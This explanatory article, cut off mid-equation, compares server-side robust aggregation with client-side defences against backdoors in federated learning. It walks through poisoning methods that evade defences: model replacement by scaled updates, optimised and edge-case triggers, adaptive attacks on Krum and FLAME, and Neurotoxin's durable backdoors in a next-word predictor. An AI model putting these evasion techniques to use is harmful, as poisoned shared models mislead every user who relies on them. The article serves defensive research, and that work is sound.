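# Client-side defences against backdoors in federated learning compared with server-side robust aggregation

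## What is a backdoor in federated learning, and where can a defence run?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many participants hold and do not share. Each participant, such as a phone or a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its name. The paper focused on phones, which hold photos and typed messages that make good training data but that few people want to upload. Google later used the method for next-word prediction on Android, Apple used it for speech recognition in Siri, and other groups have used it to link hospitals and banks (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*).

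Federated learning is vulnerable because each participant's training is hidden from everyone else. A malicious participant can send back changes that plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour, in the model that everyone then uses. The server can defend against this through robust aggregation, which combines the changes by a rule that limits the influence of unusual ones. Participants can also use a client-side defence, which means training on their own machines in a way that weakens backdoors. How the two compare depends a good deal on how training works.

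### One round of training

The literature calls the participants clients and one cycle of training a round. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a round into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the available clients. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current model and a training program.
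3. Each client runs the program on its own data.
4. The server collects the results and aggregates them.
5. The server applies the aggregate to the shared model.

What a client contributes is its update: the difference between the model it returns and the model it received. A model is, for this purpose, a long list of numbers called weights. Write w for the weights at the start of the round and Δ₁ to Δₘ for the updates of the m selected clients. Federated averaging, the standard method, then gives the new model as

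w′ = w + (n₁/n)·Δ₁ + (n₂/n)·Δ₂ + … + (nₘ/n)·Δₘ

where n₁ is the number of training examples on client 1, and so on, and n is the total over the selected clients. A client with twice the data counts twice as much. McMahan's original algorithm averages the returned models and not the updates, which comes to the same thing because the fractions add up to one.

Work on security often drops the weighting by data and uses the plain mean:

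w′ = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ)/m

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, explains that a malicious client could exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain a larger weight in the average.

### What one client in ten can do

Suppose a federation has ten clients whose updates count equally, and an attacker controlling one of them wants to raise a single model weight from 0.50 to 0.60. The model has nearly finished learning, so the nine honest updates for this weight are small and roughly cancel, and we can treat their sum as zero. The attacker trains on doctored data, reaches 0.60 and sends an update of +0.10. The average moves by 0.10/10 = 0.01, so the new weight is 0.51. Averaging has removed nine tenths of the attacker's change, and honest training in the next rounds may well undo the rest.

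Now suppose the attacker multiplies the update by ten before sending it. The average moves by 1.00/10 = 0.10 and the weight becomes 0.60. Averaging divides every update by ten but sets no limit on how large an update can be.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, demonstrated this on working models under the name of model replacement. In their image-classification test, with 100 clients of whom 10 trained in each round, one enlarged update from one client took accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% at once. A client that merely trained on doctored data, without enlarging anything, failed to plant the backdoor in one round. (Their scaling factor was 100 and not 10, because their server applied only a tenth of the average update each time.)

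According to Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) in *Attack of the Tails*, the trick works only if the model is close to convergence, because only then do the honest updates cancel out, and if the attacker has near-perfect knowledge of details such as the number of clients. An update many times larger than the others is also easy to spot if anyone is allowed to inspect it.

### Backdoors, triggers and how to score them

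A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input carries a trigger, the pattern or feature that activates it. The model handles other inputs normally. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates artificial triggers, such as a white square in the corner of a picture, from semantic ones, such as a car being green. Somebody has to add the white square to each picture, whereas green cars already appear in ordinary pictures. Bagdasaryan's image models learned to label green cars as birds, and a word predictor learned to finish chosen sentences with the attacker's word.

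The attacker needs the model to behave normally on inputs without the trigger, because an operator would notice a model that had become worse and would not release it. Researchers therefore report both the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants, and clean accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attacker wants both to be high, while a good defence lowers the attack success rate without reducing clean accuracy.

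The exact definition of these measures can change a result. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of backdoors that several clients plant together, counts only inputs that do not already belong to the attacker's target class. Without this rule, a failed attack can still appear to work, as in one test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues where it scored 10% because a tenth of the pictures really were birds, the target class.

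The attack success rate also depends on when it is measured. Dao and colleagues average it over the last 30 rounds of an attack, and separately record the backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds the rate stays above 50% after the attack stops. Twelve of the nineteen studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed reported no results for a period with only honest updates. High success rates in this literature were often measured while the attacker was still sending malicious updates.

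### Kinds of trigger and kinds of schedule

An attacker fixes a static trigger in advance, but tunes an optimised trigger against the current model so that the model already tends to treat it as a feature of the target class. Dao and colleagues tested both kinds on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, using plain averaging with no defence. A fixed patch reached an attack success rate of 58.2%, while two optimised triggers, from the attacks A3FL and IBA, reached 96.9% and 100%.

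In the benchmark, optimised triggers reached success rates of up to 60% before the attacker had poisoned anything. Part of such an attack's success therefore comes from a weakness that an honestly trained model already has, which inspecting updates cannot reveal. Optimised triggers do not always beat fixed ones. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, A3FL reached 60.1% against 65.2% for the fixed patch, which the benchmark attributes to small grey images leaving less room for tuning.

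In an edge-case attack, the attacker teaches the model a wrong label for genuine but rare inputs, without adding a pattern to them. Wang and colleagues, for example, used photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck". Formally, each example in the attacker's set has a probability of at most some small p under the input distribution. The probability is above zero because inputs that never occur are easier to detect. Honest clients hold few such examples, so their training seldom corrects the error.

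Wang's attacks worked with 0.5 to 1% of clients under the attacker's control. They harm a small, non-random group of users, such as people with uncommon handwriting or clothing that rarely appears in the training photographs. Whether such backdoors last is less clear than their reputation suggests. With plain averaging on FEMNIST, Dao's edge-case backdoor lasted 198 rounds after the attack ended, compared with 48 for the fixed patch. On CIFAR-10, its success rate barely reached 50% during the attack, and it lasted zero rounds afterward, compared with 263 for the fixed patch.

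Attacks also differ in schedule. A single-shot attack sends enlarged updates in one round, while a continuous attack sends updates over many rounds, usually of ordinary size. After a single-shot attack, the backdoor tends to fade because a neural network loses abilities that further training does not reinforce, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement the less realistic threat, and adds that a backdoor from a lone client may fade even when the client keeps attacking.

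In Dao's main tests, the attack is continuous and runs for 300 rounds. The attacker controls 10 of 100 clients, and the server draws 10 clients at random in each round. Each round therefore has one malicious update on average, though about a third of the rounds should have none.

The number of malicious updates seems to matter more than how the attackers divide the trigger among themselves. In 875 paired training runs, Lian and colleagues found that adding attackers raised attack success by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers, with equal tuning, changed attack success by −16.5 to +18.5 points.

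### Uneven data, two scales and hidden updates

Client data is normally not independent and identically distributed (non-IID), meaning that its distribution differs from client to client. For example, one person types mostly in Portuguese and another mostly about football. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, distinguish differences in labels, features and quantity, and warn that non-IID data makes poisoning easier and robust aggregation less effective. Honest clients' updates already point in different directions, so an unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data. Wang and colleagues found that filters meant to remove attackers also removed honest clients whose data was unusually diverse.

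Cross-device federated learning runs across very many phones or sensors. Avent and colleagues put the upper end at ten billion clients, with 50 to 5,000 selected per round. A client will probably take part only once in a task, the server cannot address it by name, and 5% or more of the selected clients drop out. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes that limits on computing and communication are also tighter than in federated learning among organisations.

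Daly and colleagues describe a Japanese language model for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, that trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each, drawing on 8.5 million phones in all. If all phones have equal weight, one update of normal size makes up about 0.015% of a round's average. The benchmark's assumption that the attacker controls 10% of clients would mean 850,000 compromised phones, which is a reason not to apply benchmark percentages directly to keyboards. No phone took part more than eight times in 5,000 rounds of training an English model, so an attacker would need many phones to attack such a system continuously.

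Cross-silo federated learning runs among a small number of organisations, usually no more than a hundred (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022, *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*). Each organisation has a known identity, is almost always available and can train in every round. One malicious hospital among ten fits the arithmetic above, and it can repeat its attack in every round, though the server knows which organisation sent each update.

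Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed it in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) because a single update can leak data. In a typical word model, for example, some weights change only if the user typed a particular word. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If Ana's number is 3, Ben's is 5 and the mask is 20, the server receives 23 and −15 and learns only that the total is 8. The protocol can still recover the sum when up to a third of the clients drop out, and for about a thousand clients it needs 1.73 times as much traffic as sending the updates unmasked.

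*Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes a version of secure aggregation that keeps honest updates secret even when up to a third of the devices are malicious. Attackers can still corrupt the sum, and because the masks also hide their updates, the server cannot notice a malicious update or trace it to its sender.

### The four places where a defence can act

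A defence can intervene while clients train, when the updates arrive, in the formula that combines them, or on the combined model.

| Place | What the defender can see | What the defence depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Local training, on each client | The client's own data and the model it received | Enough clients running the prescribed training |
| Screening of updates, at the server | Each client's update, no data | A server that clients trust with their updates; attackers in the minority |
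| Aggregation rule, at the server | Usually each client's update, no data | The same as for screening |
| Repair of the combined model, usually at the server | The combined model, sometimes a small clean dataset | Trustworthy clean data, or changes to the weights that cost little accuracy |

The server supplies the training program, which usually includes any client-side defence. A phone's owner has to trust that code, and the server's operator has to trust that the phone runs it. At the time of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' paper, federated learning frameworks did not check whether a client had trained correctly.

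Screening and robust aggregation both compare clients' updates with one another. Screening discards updates that look suspicious, while a robust rule may keep them all but limits their influence, for instance by taking a median instead of a mean. This comparison normally depends on most clients being honest. Fenaux and colleagues state the common assumption as at most (n − 1)/2 malicious clients out of n, rounded down, which is nine out of twenty. The server also needs to see individual updates, which allows the leakage that Bonawitz described. Secure aggregation in its usual form hides those updates from the server.

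Repair starts from the finished model, so it is compatible with secure aggregation, but it can require clean data that the server may not have. Fenaux's team retrains the combined model on 2,000 clean images, which is 4% of the training set and fewer than the average client holds. They suggest that these could come from a trusted client, public sources or users who opt in. Dao and colleagues assume the server has no clean data, arguing that holding any would conflict with the privacy guarantee of federated learning. More experiments will not settle this disagreement, because whether a server can get clean data depends on the deployment. A group of hospitals might well agree on a shared test set, while a keyboard maker would have to find people willing to donate their messages. Some repairs need no clean data because they only shrink the model's weights and add random noise.

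Most research on backdoor defences has focused on the server, so there is less evidence for client-side defences. *FAROS* (2026) sorts defences into detection before aggregation, robust aggregation and mitigation after aggregation, with no class for client-side defences. The BackFed benchmark has a client-side class, but only one of its 17 defences runs on clients.

The server receives updates but no data, so it can detect that an update is unusual but not why. An honest client can test how the model behaves on its own data, but it sees no other client's update and cannot tell who is attacking. A defence on the server applies to every client, including the attacker, but has to work without the clients' data. A malicious client need not run a client-side defence, so such a defence applies only to clients that cooperate. In the example of ten clients, it shapes nine updates, and the attacker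 can send anything as the tenth.

Google has recently moved Gboard's training from phones to servers. In the earlier system, phones computed the updates and secure aggregation hid them. In the system that Daly and colleagues now describe, phones upload encrypted training data, and servers run the training inside trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a processor that can prove which code they ran. A compromised phone can still upload false data, but it can't enlarge an update because it no longer computes one.

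## How does robust aggregation work, and how well does it stop backdoors?

Robust aggregation is meant to limit how far one client can move the model, which plain averaging does not do. The server usually has no data to test updates on, so it compares them with one another. Some rules compare individual weights and others compare whole updates, and they also differ in how they treat outliers. Most rules work well against enlarged updates. They have worked poorly against backdoors in updates of ordinary size, and in some tests the attacker did better under a robust rule than under plain averaging.

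### Four rules on the same five updates

Suppose five clients each send an update for a single weight. Four are honest and send −0.02, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.02. These cancel out, so without an attacker the weight would not change. The fifth client is malicious and tries to increase the weight.

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the five values for each weight separately and keeps the middle one. The trimmed mean, as *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) defines it, drops the b largest and b smallest values for each weight (here b is 1) and averages the rest.

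Norm clipping works on the whole update. The server measures the update's length, or norm, and shrinks it if the length exceeds a bound c:

Δ′ = Δ · min(1, c/‖Δ‖)

An update that changes two weights by 0.3 and 0.4 has a length of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. If the bound is 0.1, the server multiplies both changes by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which gives 0.06 and 0.08. This shortens the update without changing its direction. The server then averages the updates as usual. With a single weight, the length is the size of the change, and the example uses a bound of 0.03.

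| Rule | Change in the weight if the attacker sends +1.00 | Change if the attacker sends +0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.200 | +0.006 |
| Median | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Trimmed mean | +0.007 | +0.007 |
| Clipping at 0.03, then mean | +0.006 | +0.006 |

All three robust rules give the same result in both columns, because under each of them an update of +1.00 has no more effect than one of +0.03. This limits the damage from the huge outlier, but an attacker who sends +0.03 instead loses no influence.

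The median and the trimmed mean even do slightly worse than the plain mean in the right-hand column. The trimmed mean discards the malicious +0.03, but it also discards the honest −0.02, and the three remaining honest values are positive on average.

If honest training does not counteract a shift of 0.01 per round, ten rounds move the weight by 0.10, as much as model replacement achieved in one round in the earlier example. Small shifts across the millions of weights in a real model can also add up to a large one. Fenaux and colleagues observed this with an aggregation rule related to the median. Each weight changed only slightly, but together the changes moved the model a long way toward the attacker's goal.

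### Rules that look at more than one number at a time

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Researchers often call it RFA, for robust federated aggregation. For a single weight it equals the ordinary median, but for several weights the two can differ a lot. Suppose three clients each raise a different weight by 1 and leave the other two unchanged. The coordinate-wise median is 0 for every weight, so the model learns nothing. The geometric median raises every weight by a third, as the mean would. It therefore keeps more of what clients have learned when they have learned different things, while a single distant update still cannot move it far.

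Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) traces it to a 2017 paper by Blanchard and colleagues, before the trimmed mean (2018) and the geometric median (2022) were used in this field. Suppose the server receives n updates and wants to withstand f malicious ones. For each update, it adds up the distances to the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the smallest total. Honest updates should be close together, so an update with many close neighbours is probably honest. Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2.

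In the example, n is 5 and f is 1, so each update's score uses its two nearest neighbours. The outlier at +1.00 scores 0.98 + 0.99 = 1.97, while −0.01 and +0.01 tie for the lowest score at 0.03, so Krum rejects the outlier as intended. If the attacker instead sends +0.03, the honest +0.02 scores lowest because it now has a close neighbour on each side. The weight then moves by 0.02, more than three times as far as under plain averaging. If the attacker sends +0.015, Krum selects the malicious update itself. Krum doesn't average it with the others, so the attacker decides the whole round. Multi-Krum reduces this influence by averaging several low-scoring updates.

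The robust learning rate (RLR) takes a vote on each weight. The server counts +1 for every update that raises the weight and −1 for every update that lowers it. If the total reaches a threshold in either direction, the server applies the average update. Otherwise, it applies the average with the sign reversed. The reasoning is that a backdoor pushes certain weights in a direction that honest clients do not share, so the vote on those weights should be split. In the example, three updates point up and two point down, so the total is +1. With a threshold of three, the server would reverse the average and lower the weight by 0.20. RLR does not shrink updates, so on its own it would leave the +1.00 outlier at full size in that average. It also reverses the average for weights on which honest clients merely disagree.

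FLAME (2022) combines screening, clipping and noise. The server first compares the directions of the updates using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It groups similar updates and discards those outside the main group. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length, so the operator doesn't have to choose a bound. In the example, the five lengths are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 1.00, so the bound would be 0.02. Finally, the server adds random noise to the result to mask whatever is left of a backdoor.

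FoolsGold assumes that malicious clients send similar updates because they share a goal, so it reduces the weight of updates that point in very similar directions. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes on its own clean data, which many servers don't have.

### What happened in BackFed

Dao and colleagues ran most of these rules against the same attacks in their BackFed benchmark. The CIFAR-10 tests again used 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and drew ten at random in each round. Honest clients first trained the model for 2,000 rounds, to a clean accuracy of 74.0%. Each defence then ran for 300 rounds without an attack so that training could adjust to it. After that, the malicious clients doctored 20 of the 64 images in each of their training batches, without knowing the server's rule or the other clients' updates.

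The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 in per cent. For FLAME the benchmark has no single-shot result.

| Rule | Fixed patch, continuous | A3FL trigger, continuous | IBA trigger, continuous | Fixed patch, single-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Median | 59.5 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 81.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 23.3 |
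| Krum | 5.1 | 31.9 | 100.0 | 75.8 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| RLR | 11.3 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 0.0 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 99.6 | 100.0 | – |

The ranking of the rules depends heavily on the attacker's schedule. The trimmed mean was among the worst rules against a continuous attack but nearly perfect against enlarged updates sent in a single round. Krum did well against the continuous attack but failed against the enlarged updates. Dao and colleagues attribute this failure to the enlarged updates lying far from the honest ones but close to each other, which gives them the near neighbours that Krum selects for. Because the attacker chooses the schedule, the operator can rely only on a rule's worst result across schedules.

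The trimmed mean raised the attack's success by 24 points, to 82.6%. Dao and colleagues point out that lightly doctored training data produces updates only subtly different from honest ones. That explains why the rule didn't help, but not why it made the attack more successful. One possible reason is that trimming removed honest values that would have opposed the attacker, as it did in the five-client example.

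The experimental set-up may be another reason. Dao and colleagues fixed the server's learning rate, the fraction of the combined update that the server applies, at 0.1 for every defence that uses one. This leaves open whether the trimmed mean ran at a higher effective rate. In a separate test, a higher rate made the fixed patch more successful during the attack and quicker to fade afterward. The trimmed mean showed both effects, with its backdoor lasting 20 rounds after the attack stopped, compared with 263 under plain averaging.

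RLR's averages are also misleading. Under each of the continuous attacks on CIFAR-10, the success rate reached 100% in at least one round, even where the average was 11.3% or lower. An operator who stopped training at such a round would release a fully backdoored model and, without knowing the trigger, would have no way to tell.

Results differ again on FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset. The benchmark splits it across 3,550 clients, one per writer, and draws 30 in each round. The median cut the fixed patch's success rate from 65.2% to 26.4%, while the geometric median raised it to 99.4%. Krum held it to 0.2%, but an edge-case backdoor succeeded 96.5% of the time under Krum, slightly more often than under plain averaging. RLR stopped every backdoor except IBA, which succeeded 73.9% of the time. But a model trained from scratch under RLR classified only 27.9% of ordinary characters correctly,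 so RLR seems to have blocked much of what the model would have learned from honest clients as well.

### Why optimised triggers get through

IBA is the only attack that none of these rules handled, and one experiment suggests this is because it can succeed even when most malicious updates are removed. Dao and colleagues gave a Multi-Krum server the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which no real server knows, and had it discard that many. Against the fixed patch, this removed 83% of the malicious updates and reduced the success rate to 12.2%. Against IBA, it removed 82%, but the success rate stayed at 100%.

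Better detection of the same kind would probably not have changed much. As noted earlier, an optimised trigger can work on many inputs before any poisoning starts. The attacker's updates only have to strengthen that effect, and the one-fifth of them that passed the filter were enough. An aggregation rule limits what clients add to the model, but it does not directly address weaknesses introduced by honest clients' updates.

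RLR is the partial exception, and the reason is uncertain. Dao and colleagues suggest that reversing some weights breaks the link between the target class and the features that the trigger imitates, but general damage to the model would produce a similar drop.

Robust aggregation also has difficulty with triggers that occur naturally, such as a pair of sunglasses on a face. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) report high attack success rates with such triggers under the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and FLAME in *Beyond Corner Patches*.

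Published attack results also deserve some suspicion. In the ICLR 2026 version of BackFed, Dao and colleagues report that bugs in the official code of several attacks had inflated their performance. A3FL's code, for example, allowed pixel values that no real image can have. Fixing this made the attack much weaker, but it still beat most of the defences, as the table shows.

### Why honest updates look like outliers

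All these comparisons assume that honest clients send roughly similar updates, and with non-IID data they don't. A client whose photographs are mostly of ships strengthens the weights that lead to the answer "ship" and weakens some of those that lead to other answers. A client with mostly frogs changes the same weights quite differently. These two updates may be further from each other than either is from a malicious update, because the attacker trains on a mixture of ordinary and doctored images, so its update may well fall near the middle of the honest ones.

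If the honest clients in the five-client example disagreed ten times as strongly, sending −0.20, −0.10, +0.10 and +0.20, and the attacker sent +0.30, the median would be +0.10. The attacker would achieve the whole change it needed in the earlier example in one round, despite the robust rule, with an update that looks no odder than before. The attacker's influence grows in step with the disagreement among honest clients, and the server cannot tighten the rule without discarding more of what those clients have learned.

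BackFed's figures for screening rules show how the same problem affects honest clients. Recall is the share of malicious updates that a rule catches, and precision is the share of discarded updates that are malicious. With ten of 100 clients malicious and ten drawn per round, rounds with at least one attacker have about 1.5 malicious updates on average. Discarding updates at random would therefore give a precision of about 15% in those rounds.

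Against the fixed patch on CIFAR-10, FLAME's precision was 4.1% and its recall 11.5%. It discarded honest clients at a higher rate than malicious ones, which would help explain why the attack succeeded more often under FLAME (84.2%) than with no defence (58.2%). FLAME also discarded 39.3% of the updates in rounds with no attacker.

Other screening rules had troubles of their own:

- DeepSight inspects each returned model for signs of a well-trained backdoor and then groups the clients. Against the fixed patch on FEMNIST it caught 93.7% of malicious updates with a precision of 58.1%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 10.4% and 6.7%.
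- BackdoorIndicator plants a harmless test task in the model and checks how it fares in the clients' copies. It caught nearly all malicious updates in four of the five CIFAR-10 attacks, but only because it flagged almost everybody, including 99.1% of the clients in rounds without an attack.
- FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients whose updates do not fit. On FEMNIST its precision was about 10.5%, which is what a lottery would score there. With 3,550 clients and 30 places per round, a client returns about once in 118 rounds, so the server had hardly any history to go on.

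DeepSight's recall differed ninefold between two standard benchmarks, so one dataset isn't enough to judge a screening rule. An operator can't know in advance which benchmark a new deployment will resemble.

### An attacker who knows the rule

BackFed's attacker doesn't know which defence it faces. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux and colleagues instead assume an attacker that knows the aggregation rule and its settings, and sees every honest update in the round before sending its own. They borrowed this approach from cryptography, where designers assume a very well-informed opponent, reasoning that a system that survives one will also survive weaker ones.

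In one experiment, 20 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and the number of malicious clients was raised, up to eight, until each defence broke, meaning that the attack success rate exceeded 50%. Norm clipping and Krum both broke with a single malicious client, at success rates of 90.5% and 97.3%. FLAME broke with two. Against FLAME, the success rate was 55.6% with two malicious clients and 98.3% with eight.

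The test also included median of means and Multi-Metrics. Median of means splits the clients into random groups, averages each group's updates, and takes the median of those averages for each weight. It withstood one attacker, but with two the backdoor succeeded 99.8% of the time. Multi-Metrics scores each update on three measures of its distance from the others and averages the 30% with the best scores. It was the strongest single defence tested, but it failed with four attackers.

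The contrast with BackFed's results is most telling for Krum, which held a static trigger to a 5.1% success rate when the attacker ignored the aggregation rule. When the attacker adapted to the rule, a single malicious client in 20 reached 97.3%, helped by the fact that Krum adopts one client's update whole. Fenaux and colleagues found that any norm-clipping bound loose enough for the model to learn properly also let one such attacker succeed.

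### Large and small deviations

Fenaux and colleagues explain these failures with one quantity, the deviation δ, which is the distance between the average update honest clients would send and the average update malicious clients would send. In the five-client example, the honest average is zero, so δ is 1.00 for the large outlier and 0.03 for the discreet one.

Screening and robust aggregation work better when δ is larger, because a distant update is easier to spot and shrinks more when the server caps it. Each such defence should therefore have a threshold δ₁ above which it stops any backdoor. Repairing the combined model works better when δ is smaller. The server can remove a small planted change by retraining the model on clean data, but removing a large one would take so much retraining that the model's ordinary abilities would suffer. There should therefore also be a threshold δ₂ below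 which repair succeeds.

An attacker can evade a server that only screens updates by keeping the deviation small, or one that only retrains by making it large. If the server does both, the attacker has to find a deviation between δ₂, the limit of what retraining removes, and δ₁, the level above which screening catches it. For example, if screening catches everything above 0.10 and retraining removes everything below 0.04, a deviation of 0.07 gets through. If retraining can remove everything up to 0.12, no deviation gets through.

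This also explains why combining defences may achieve little. Fine-tuning and pruning (deleting weights that seem unused) both remove small deviations, so using them together still leaves large ones in place. FLAME's clipping and clustering both target large deviations, clipping in length and clustering in direction. On this account, the noise is the only part of FLAME that does much against small deviations, and it wasn't enough once the attacker had two clients.

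The theory implies that outlier defences should work best against enlarged updates, but in BackFed, Krum did much worse against them than against ordinary ones. Malicious updates can cluster and make each other look less like outliers, which a single distance from the honest average doesn't capture. The theory assumes that most clients are honest, and enough honest neighbours should prevent this. Still, δ leaves out direction and clustering, which matter as well as distance.

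### Adding repair to screening

To test the combination, Fenaux and colleagues added a repair step to each rule. They based it on super-fine-tuning, which retrains a backdoored model on clean data while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. The original version often ruined their federated models because the weights grew out of control when the learning rate was high. They fixed this by limiting the size of each training step. The server then retrained the combined model on 2,000 clean images for 100 passes.

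| Defence | Malicious clients needed, out of 20 | Needed after adding repair | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9% |
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5% |

With repair alone, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time with one malicious client. When repair was combined with Krum, FLAME or Multi-Metrics, the attack's success rate stayed below 50% even with eight malicious clients, the largest number tested. A success rate of 35.5% is still a risk, because it might be enough for an attacker who can present the trigger several times in slightly different photographs.

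Combining median of means with retraining did not increase the number of attackers it could withstand, and norm clipping improved only a little. Both rules let every update contribute something, so an attacker can push as far as the rule allows in every round. The three combinations that survived all discard whole updates. To keep their updates from being discarded, attackers have to stay close to the honest clients, and the backdoor that remains is apparently weak enough for retraining to remove.

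The combined models scored between 74.9% and 79.6% on ordinary images with eight attackers present, compared with 84.6% for an undefended model. Screening causes part of that loss. Krum, for example, scored 79.9% without repair and 76.0% with it.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated the test with non-IID data, distributing the images unevenly by the same method as BackFed. The three combinations again held against eight attackers, with attack success rates of 12.6% to 37.9%. The single defences broke with one to four attackers. Among them, FLAME broke with four attackers instead of the previous two, while Multi-Metrics broke with two instead of four. Uneven data therefore does not weaken every rule against every attack, even if it generally makes the server's task harder. The combinations also held on MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits.

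An operator has no trigger to test with, so it's hard to tell whether retraining has removed the backdoor and when to stop. In all twelve cases the team checked, the pass with the best clean accuracy was also the best of those that kept the attack's success rate below 50%. At least in this setting, an operator could therefore use clean accuracy alone to decide when to stop. Using more than 2,000 clean images brought almost no further benefit.

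### How far the assumptions hold

Few real attackers could see every honest update before sending their own. A client normally sees only the model it receives and the update it computes. To read other clients' updates, it would have to break into the server or intercept those clients' traffic. In *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) catalogue published attacks by what the attacker must know. The attacks they describe as relying on honest clients' updates mostly aim to stop the model from learning rather than to plant a backdoor.

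Because the attacker in Fenaux's tests has so much information, a defence that survives should also survive a less informed attacker using the same methods. But a defence that fails these tests might still be hard for a real attacker to beat.

A realistic attacker can still estimate the honest updates by having malicious clients train honestly on ordinary data, and these clients also receive a new model whenever the server selects them. The estimates should be good only when clients hold similar data. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that uses small changes to evade Krum and the trimmed mean, and needs only the average and spread of the honest updates. Krum's true success rate against a competent attacker with ordinary access probably lies somewhere between BackFed's 5% and Fenaux's 97%, a range too wide to help an operator much with planning.

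The other large assumption is that the server has clean data. Whether it can get 2,000 suitable images depends on the deployment, and the theory requires them to come from the same distribution as the clients' data as a whole. If one trusted hospital supplies them all, retraining may bias the model toward that hospital's patients. If the trusted client is malicious, the repair step becomes the easiest place to plant a backdoor, because the server retrains on that client's data after all the screening is over.

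Fenaux and colleagues also designed both the attacks and the defence. They argue that the best attack on a screening rule is also the best attack on that rule combined with repair, so they reused the same attacks. The argument holds only if those attacks were the best possible and if size determines whether a backdoor survives retraining. An attacker could instead simulate the repair step on its own clean data and search for a backdoor that survives it, which would be a harder test than any in the paper.

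They tested established attacks with eight malicious clients, and most reached only 3 to 4%. Model replacement against Krum with repair reached 21.7%, which is consistent with Krum's weakness against enlarged updates in BackFed. The tests did not include IBA or A3FL. Retraining on clean images may not remove a weakness that honest training produced, so the combination's success so far is little evidence of how well it would stop optimised triggers.

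## Can honest clients erase a backdoor by changing their local training?

Once a backdoor gets past the server's aggregation rule, every client receives it with the next model. Honest clients then train that model on clean data, much as the server does in the repair step that Fenaux and colleagues tested. This ordinary training sometimes removes the backdoor, but BackFed showed that it can take hundreds of rounds.

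Several client-side defences try to remove backdoors faster by changing how honest clients train. They can remove a backdoor within a few rounds once the attacker has left, but are much less effective while the attacker is still taking part.

### Why some backdoors fade and others last

In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) use a single weight to explain why backdoors fade. Suppose an attacker raises the weight to plant a backdoor, then stops taking part in training. If honest clients need that weight for their own task, their updates will eventually push it back. If they hardly use it, nothing pushes it back and the backdoor stays.

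A malicious client can make its backdoor harder for honest clients to erase by planting it in weights they change little. Before training, it looks at how the shared model changed in the previous round to estimate which weights honest clients are changing most. It then leaves those weights alone and plants the backdoor in the others. This restricts the attacker little, because most of the length of an honest update comes from a small number of weights.

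"Neurotoxin: Durable Backdoors in Federated Learning" tested its attack on next-word prediction with text from Reddit, using 8,000 simulated devices, ten per round, and a server that clipped updates. After the attacker left, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% in 11 rounds and to zero in 24. The Neurotoxin backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. Neurotoxin also made backdoors with single-word triggers possible. In earlier attacks, honest updates had almost always overwritten these.

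### What a training step does to the attacker's trace

*FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general account based on the shape of the loss, which measures how wrong a model's answers are. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the weights. Each training step moves the weights downhill by the gradient times a small number η, the learning rate. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the loss, or how the gradient changes as the weights move. Curvature is high in a narrow valley and zero on level ground.

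Let w be the current weights and v the weights the model would have had without the attack. The difference e = v − w is the attacker's trace. Now suppose an honest client trained both versions for one step on the same examples, with g standing for the gradient:

v′ = v − η·g(v)

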